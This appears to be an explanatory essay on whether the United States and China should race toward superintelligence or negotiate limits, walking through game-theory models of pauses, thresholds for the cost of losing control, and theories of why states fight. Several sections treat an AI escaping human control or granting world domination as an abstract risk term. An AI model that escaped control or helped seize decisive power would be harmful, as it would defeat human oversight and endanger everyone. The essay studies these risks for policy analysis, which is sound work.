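# When great powers negotiate over AI instead of racing for decisive strategic advantage

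## What is the choice between racing and negotiating over AI?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has to decide how to respond to the other's progress. It can try to build the most powerful systems first, try to stop its rival by force, or agree with its rival on limits that bind them both. Some researchers, company heads and officials think this choice matters more than it would in an industry like cars or shipbuilding, where the country that comes second can still do well. They expect a future kind of AI that would let its first owner dominate everyone else.

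### The prize

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above frogs or field mice. Nobody has built it. (The US government's "super intelligence", or "SI", is a looser label for advanced AI, and officials use it for systems that already exist.)

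The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the goal of the race, a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. Rivals could no longer resist or punish such a project.

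The leading countries are months apart in AI today. People who expect one of them to gain a decisive lead usually argue that AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AI system that is good at it helps to build a better system, which is better still at building the next. A developer can also run many copies at once. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI begins to do research at ten times the human pace. The rival reaches the same point six months later, but by then the leader has done the equivalent of five years' work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that this argument depends heavily on speed, because other states could keep up if capabilities grew gradually. Superintelligence would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and scholars dispute whether it could.

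### Race, attack or negotiate

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get there before a rival, even if that means doing less safety work. A government can fear superintelligence and still choose to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China goes ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and it considers these equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence, since 10% is less than 20%.

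A way to push that 20% below 10% would change the answer. One is preventive war, which is started now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later and would here target data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might persuade itself that cyberattacks or conventional strikes would stay limited. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that an intelligence explosion visibly under way would make an attack more likely.

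The alternative to racing is negotiated restraint, which means limits on AI development or use that rival states accept because the others accept them too. Some writers want to race first and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give time for safety work and let Washington set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China does not respond while the lead grows, and then either submits to the regime or loses a war without doing more damage than the United States could bear.

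### A ladder of agreements

People who favour "negotiating over AI" may have very different agreements in mind. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. An incident hotline. Each government can reach the other quickly when an AI system does something dangerous. Neither gives up any capability. The United States and China agreed on such a channel in September 2026, together with a dialogue on risks and benefits, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported.
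2. An exchange of testing practice. Specialists compare how they look for dangerous abilities in a model and how they keep it under control. There is a Cold War precedent: the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when its rival loses control.
3. A ban on particular uses. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, and no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
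4. Verified limits on training. The parties cap, say, the computing power that goes into a single model, and each has the means to check that the others comply. This is the first step on the ladder at which a government must slow its own developers and let a rival look at what they are doing.
5. A mutual pause. Both sides stop developing superintelligence for a time.

A hotline commits governments to much less than a pause does, which explains some statements that otherwise look contradictory. On 19 November 2026, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A day later, he announced that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*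 by jacquesthibs (2026). These positions are compatible if the guardrails are limited to modest measures such as a hotline. A working hotline is therefore poor evidence that either government would stop a training run.

### Two dilemmas

Game theorists have two simple models of rivals who would both be better off if they both held back, but who may fail to do so. In the tables below, the first number is an outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. Only the order of the numbers distinguishes the two games.

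In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the United States races, China reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when each could have had 10 by holding back.

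In a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained, and races only from fear that it is not. The numbers here are Katzke and Futerman's:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back has dropped from 12 to 2. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by leaving it. Mutual racing is stable too, so which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. If the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one in nine, so with these payoffs a government needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. Katzke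 and Futerman conclude more generally that an agreement could hold even with far from perfect inspection, provided both sides see mutual restraint as vastly better than a race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the more certain Washington is that China will hold back, the more it can expect to gain by cheating, so greater confidence doesn't help. Inspectors would have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to start racing again before the cheater gets the payoff of 12.

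Which table describes AI depends on what a leader thinks superintelligence would be worth to a country that got it alone. Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust dilemma because the winner, too, would face a risk of war, a risk of losing control of the system, and a concentration of power that could end its own democracy. Their reasoning is sound for a government that believes in those dangers and wants security above all, which is the kind of government they assume. For a leader who thinks the system will obey, and who wants primacy as well as safety, the payoff from getting it alone is the 12. One such leader is enough to prevent cooperation, because a rival who knows that he will race has no reason to hold back.

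### How far apart the players are

Only the United States and China are serious contenders. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world bipolar and reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models.) Spending is also lopsided. In *United States vs China*, a compilation of public figures from October 2026, Heffernan (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would spend roughly $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's major players.

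The models themselves are much closer. Heffernan reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads by around six and a half months. The institute estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese labs recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On Arena, a ranking in which people compare the answers of two models, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. These figures are second-hand and measure different things, but they don't suggest that the gap has closed. In July 2025, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* already put leading open models such as DeepSeek's roughly half a year behind the frontier.

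Half a year is also about as long as the United States could slow down alone. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Democracies might have somewhat longer than that, since Chinese labs would have no newer American models to distil. A slowdown beyond that needs China's consent or a bigger lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

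The two governments have different degrees of control over AI. In the United States, private firms, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the leading systems and understand them better than their regulators do. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, even where its interests differ from those of the companies. So when the American government promises restraint, it is also making a promise about what private companies will do.

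### Is there a race at all?

Policymakers in Washington talk as if the United States were in a race for AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, and in September 2026 the president declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Politicians in both parties use this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, both on beating China.

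It is less clear what winning would mean. Leicht distinguishes a military victory, an economic one that resembles a race to secure oil, and a hybrid in which a great power trades access to AI for allegiance. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. That is a contest for market share, which a country can lose without being dominated. The US government has also allowed some exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, which it would probably not do if it were convinced that it was racing for world domination.

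Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that a race to AGI is under way between American companies, which use the threat of China to fend off regulation.

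Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has a single cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but they have a fraction of the money that Western labs have. Published plans are weak evidence of what a state might do in secret. Stronger evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state programme would need to do. However, the case comes largely from one circle, since the *Transformer* article is based on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

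Some newer evidence points the other way. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's authoritative journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though the article did not call for slowing down. Chinese companies are talking openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs, who collected these statements, has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding still fits what Beijing has published and funded, but it fits the ambitions of Chinese companies less well than it did in 2025.

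The dispute matters to the choice between racing and negotiating because, in a trust dilemma, the only reason to race is the belief that a rival is racing. That belief can be false, and it can also be self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the American action plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

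## When does a state gain more from a mutual pause than from a race?

A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma differ only in the payoff a country gets from racing while its rival holds back. Several researchers have tried to derive that payoff from more basic quantities, such as how likely a racing country is to lose control of its AI and how bad that would be. Nobody can measure these quantities, but their formulas show how large the danger must be, compared with the prize, before a self-interested government does better by pausing.

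### How dangerous a race can get

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

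A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the two teams, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such enemies know everything about each other, and their capabilities are 1.3 and 1.0. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 1.0. The laggard could match that only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it has no reason to try. The leader can't be any more careful without giving the laggard a reason to compete, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. Closer races are more dangerous. If the lead were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.9, and the risk would be 10%.

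The table gives the average risk of disaster from the same formulas when each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect. It is more surprising that knowledge raises it too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help. (There are exceptions. With low enmity, and when cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

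The teams in this model cannot stay out of the race, and they never consider a disaster worse than a bitter enemy's victory. So a government can use the model to judge how dangerous a race would be, but not when to prefer a pause.

### Katzke and Futerman turn the case for racing around

Katzke and Futerman start from two premises used by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. They then ask what else would follow if both were true.

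A race risks war because China has a reason to attack an American project that will soon leave it defenceless. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. First, it might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no rival to beat. Second, Washington might keep the project secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. Third, China might hold back because it expects to win, but this is plausible only in a very close race, which leaves no time for safety work. If Chinese spies can steal the system, the American lead is worth little, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

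If the premises hold, it is also easier to lose control of the system. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves engineers little time to check whether their methods of control still work, and the system is by assumption strong enough to defeat the world's armies. If the engineers do keep control, some company, project leader or security agency has the same advantage over its fellow citizens that the country has over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think that would make a coup far more likely.

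This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both premises. It has less force against someone who only wants America to keep a general lead in technology, a view that Katzke and Futerman say dominated US politics when they wrote.

Katzke and Futerman also answer the objection that nobody could check such a deal. Citing work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they say arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat also reveals secrets that an enemy could use. They expect that problem to defeat a treaty on AI in general, since military and civilian systems look alike and will be everywhere. But they think a project to build superintelligence should be easier to inspect, because it would need the very largest data centres, which other states can observe from outside, and no part of the economy would depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.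 They admit that this could change if developers learn to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both governments prefer restraint. That can't be right in general, because people regularly accept non-negligible risks when the prize is large enough, so the argument needs numbers for both the risks and the prize.

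### A formula for the choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) gives a formula for answering this question. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, but its mathematics is simple enough to check. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Two states each choose to pause or to race. Four quantities describe their situation:

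- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the winner is than a loser who survives. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W. With W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and with W = 0.7 it gets 0.3.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them caused it. A disaster is worth −C.
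- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how much luck there is in who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula somebody always wins, so "luck" is a better name for what it does.

The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a state that wins the race has a 15% chance of losing control.

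If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's own capability. At parity, with σ = 0.1, this raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its expected payoff is:

> P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here r is the rival's safety level. The first bracket covers the case where the state wins, and the state gets 1 if its system is safe and −C if it isn't. The second covers the case where the rival wins, and the state gets 1 − W if the rival's system is safe and −C if it isn't.

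At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives these payoffs:

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races, its rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **It pauses, its rival races** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06), but both do better if they both pause (0.50) than if they both race (0.28). When C is 4, they face a trust dilemma. Racing against a rival that pauses brings only 0.20, so a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, though only slightly if the rival races.

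### Where the thresholds lie

Roussel and colleagues work out the values of C at which a state changes its mind. Write L for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ, which measures the boost from racing. The cooperation threshold is the value of C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses:

> C = [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

The unilateral-break threshold is the value above which it pauses even if its rival races:

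> C = [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

At parity L is 0.5. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. The cooperation threshold is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The unilateral-break threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. Changing W or σ moves both of them:

| At parity | Racing is the only stable outcome below | Pausing is best regardless above |
|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
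| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage favors a pause because a state has less to fear from losing if the loser still gets 0.3. More luck also favors a pause because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. With σ = 0.2, a state that races while its rival pauses has a 68% chance of winning, compared with 82% when σ = 0.1.

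Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In Preemption, below the lower threshold, both states race. In Safe Harmony, above the upper threshold, both pause. In Trust, between the two thresholds, a state's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the confidence it needs for pausing to be the best choice is about 79% when C is 2, 31% when C is 4, and 3% when C is 8. (With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, 11% was enough.) So among governments worried enough to want a deal, the more worried a government is, the less reassurance it needs.

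With W = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a disaster would be than defeat, in units of the gap between defeat and victory. A government that considers human extinction and life under its rival equally bad has a C of 0, and at parity it races. The physicist Arthur Compton must have had a very large C. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere.

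### A pause in which somebody still wins

Under the formula, a state that pauses keeps its chance of winning, a feature Roussel and colleagues don't discuss. When both states pause, one of them therefore still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. The 0.50 for a mutual pause is a 50% chance of total victory and a 50% chance of total defeat, so the formula describes two countries that both develop the technology very carefully. In a real pause, nobody gets superintelligence, and each country keeps what it has today for as long as the pause lasts.

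Whether a state prefers a mutual pause depends heavily on how much it values the present. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a paused rival expects a payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If it values the present at 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win, it prefers a mutual pause only when C is above about 4. If it values the present at more than about 0.7, it prefers a mutual pause even when C is 0.

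This explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. Katzke and Futerman assume a state that considers Chinese dominance and human extinction equally bad. Its C is therefore 0, and it would race if it valued a mutual pause at Roussel and colleagues' 0.50. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite result because their state is satisfied with its present security and gives mutual restraint a payoff of 10, far above anything it could get by racing. A government may therefore want a pause either because it is very afraid of losing control or because it is content with the world as it is. A government that has neither reason, because it hopes that AI will end its country's decline or overturn the international order, will race.

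### When one side is ahead

At parity, the two states always have the same thresholds. If one state has a lead of 0.2, with W still at 1 and σ at 0.1, their thresholds differ. The laggard can make up only 0.15 of that lead by dropping its precautions. If both make the same choice, the leader wins 88% of the time and the laggard 12%.

The leader's thresholds fall to −0.4 and 1.4, and the laggard's rise to 3.6 and 16.4. At C = 2, the leader expects to win anyway and has little to gain from a risky sprint. It pauses even if the laggard races, because pausing then gives it 0.51 and racing would give it 0.45. The laggard can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader is being careful. It races because it expects 0.21 from racing and only 0.12 from pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. The gap rules out the mutual pause that was possible at parity, when C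 = 2 fell within the range where the outcome depends on trust.

A higher C reverses this. Once C is above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause when the leader does, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. At parity, that requires a C of 8.9. Whether a lead helps an agreement therefore depends on how much the laggard fears AI. A lead makes a moderately fearful laggard gamble, but a more fearful one pauses because it no longer has to worry that the leader will race.

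In this model, the laggard's fear of AI matters more than what the United States would do with a bigger lead, which is what American strategists who want one tend to think about. At C = 2, a bigger American lead gives China more reason to cut corners.

The laggard has less reason to gamble if losing is less terrible. At C = 2, reducing the winner's advantage to 0.6 would be enough for the laggard to cooperate, because it lowers the laggard's cooperation threshold from 3.6 to 1.7. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a similar result with a different model. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. A companion study, *The IAEA Solution*, describes a bargain that suits unequal rivals, in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology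 and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side would lose something it wants by breaking it.

### RAND's version, and what catching a cheat is worth

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, offers a simpler model, which covers AGI but not superintelligence. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

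Accelerating against a slower rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but reduces its payoff by c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which works like the trust dilemma. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With c = 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, instead of the 6 each they would get at the baseline pace. With c = 3, the baseline pace is stable, provided each country expects the other to keep to it.

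A country in this model never slows down alone, however large c is, because its rival's acceleration already brings the full cost. Roussel and colleagues instead make the danger depend on who wins. In their model, a state that pauses alone at parity, with σ = 0.1, cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%, because it might still win and would then do so safely. Their Safe Harmony world at parity depends entirely on that small reduction. Relying on it seems unwise, since a country that really stops cannot finish first.

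Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game, so a country also has to consider what it earns from AI before then. If the countries' choices can't depend on what the other did before, mutual restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when the baseline pace earns more in the meantime than acceleration does. The second condition looks hard to meet, because the AI companies that move fastest have been earning a lot of money.

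The countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate permanently once it catches the other cheating. If we assume for simplicity that earnings along the way are the same at either pace, restraint holds as long as c is more than 1.6 times the chance that AGI arrives within a single round. With c = 1, which led to a prisoner's dilemma in a one-off choice, restraint now holds if that chance is below 62.5%. Even with c = 0.2, it holds if the chance is below 12.5%.

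A round in this model is the time it takes one side to notice that the other has cheated. Inspectors can therefore sustain an agreement between governments that would both cheat if they could do so undetected, but only if the inspectors detect cheating quickly compared with how fast the technology advances.

Not everyone thinks that c could be large enough to matter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety, since defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and a loss of control lies in the future. Under that assumption, each state does as little safety work as it can get away with. The assumption fairly describes a government that discounts the future heavily, but a government that thought a loss of control was just as near as defeat would have no reason to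 put relative capability ahead of safety.

### What each side should know about the other

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that rivals should withhold information from each other only in some races, which qualifies what Armstrong and colleagues' table suggests. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only improves a state's odds. They call the amount by which a small lead improves those odds "decisiveness", which is equal to 1 divided by σ.

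Knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drop their precautions in order to win when they discover they are close. In a simulation of two very hostile states, the harmful effect is larger only when decisiveness is above about 6, which means a σ below about 0.17. Roussel and colleagues' two settings are σ = 0.1, where open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy, and σ = 0.2, where it is safer.

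Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to discourage the Americans, but they believed they were far behind and built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Soviets might have prevented that race by credibly revealing how few they had. Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect because it publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States rushed its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it, and the missile race was mostly about numbers rather than neglected safety.

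The United States and China can follow each other's AI progress quite well through published models and public rankings, and they are about half a year apart. If small leads prove decisive, the two countries are in the most dangerous part of the model.

During a pause, a state needs to know whether its rival is complying, but inspectors who check this will usually also learn something about how capable the rival is. That does no harm while the pause lasts. If the pause collapses, however, the two states will resume racing with better knowledge of how close they are, which in a race for decisive advantage is worse than if they had never allowed inspections. Inspections that reveal only whether a state is complying would therefore be very valuable.

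### How far to trust these models

The 15% risk is the least secure number in Roussel and colleagues' results. They base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Other values are just as defensible, and they change the thresholds. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a 5% risk means that the outcome depends on trust when C is between 2.9 and 5.2. A 30% risk widens that range to between 0.6 and 21.3. This happens because the formula uses the same number for the risk that a racing state takes and the speed it gains by taking it. More dangerous shortcuts therefore make states in the model keener on a deal and less willing to stop without one, but in reality a reckless shortcut might save very little time.

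Roussel and colleagues' game also ends after one move. They expect that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. A pause that both sides want at first could therefore break down later, as the technology starts to look safe. Their race also ends as soon as one state wins, although the loser might well continue and build a dangerous system of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk, and every race became more dangerous because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

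None of these models lets a state attack its rival, though a laggard with a 12% chance of winning might well consider it. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make states more likely to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and to fear that the balance of power is shifting. A formula that includes only C omits those dangers, so it probably makes racing look better than it is. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though an American president may care more about the next election than about any of the payoffs above.

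The largest difficulty is that governments act on the value of C they believe in, and nobody knows what value that is. Roussel and colleagues argue that it has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but it doesn't show that C has risen relative to the prize, which is what the thresholds depend on. The American government's talk of a race for global dominance suggests that the perceived prize has grown too.

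The two governments may also disagree about C. Suppose that they are at parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and that one puts C at 4 and the other at 1. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one then gets −0.18 if it races and −0.31 if it pauses, so it races too. It would pause alone only if its C were above 8.9. A mutual pause thus depends on the less worried government. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a similar result for political systems. If democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, a democracy will still take more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy.

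## Can rivals make a deal that survives a shift in power?

Two governments can fail to agree on a pause even when both prefer it to a race. They would make their promises while they are roughly equal but have to keep them later, when one may be far stronger. Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, because it helps explain why countries go to war.

### Why rational states fight

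Both sides in a war would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement ends it, because they would have avoided the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational governments from finding such a bargain.

In his example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

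The same reasoning applies to unequal states. Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause A and B losses equal to fractions *a* and *b* of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. A stronger state can insist on a larger share, but some range remains as long as fighting causes any losses. A more valuable prize narrows the range, because the same losses are a smaller fraction of the prize. If two equally strong states were dividing $1,000 and war would still cost each of them $20, each would insist on at least $480. That leaves room for a deal, so the size of a prize can't explain a war by itself.

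Fearon gives two main reasons why bargaining fails. One is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it has reasons to bluff or keep them secret. If both states in the example were certain of victory, each would think war worth $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and Japan would have spoiled its war plan by revealing it.

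The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war. The declining state needn't expect an invasion. It attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders were afraid of what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. (Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the First World War on its own, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one.)

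Two countries can't both dominate each other, so a decisive strategic advantage is a prize they can't divide. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since states can pay each other, trade concessions on other matters or even draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over such prizes are commitment problems too. Even when the prize can't be divided, there are bargains that both states would prefer to war, but they can't bind themselves to keep them.

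Powell finds that commitment problems lead to war when power shifts greatly and quickly. He also warns against overstating the role of ignorance in causing war. In the late 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Greater openness about AI could likewise make a state more willing to fight if it revealed that a rival was about to take a decisive lead.

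### A winner can ignore its earlier promises

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney finds both of Fearon's problems in AI. A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting systems are. Outsiders will know even less once companies keep their best models for internal use.

Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. A state that breaks a treaty today loses some trade and cooperation with other countries. A state with a decisive advantage no longer has to worry about that, since by definition nobody can punish it. If the leading country could guarantee that it would share the wealth from superintelligence and leave its rivals alone, they would find this far more attractive than a nuclear war, but it has no way to guarantee this.

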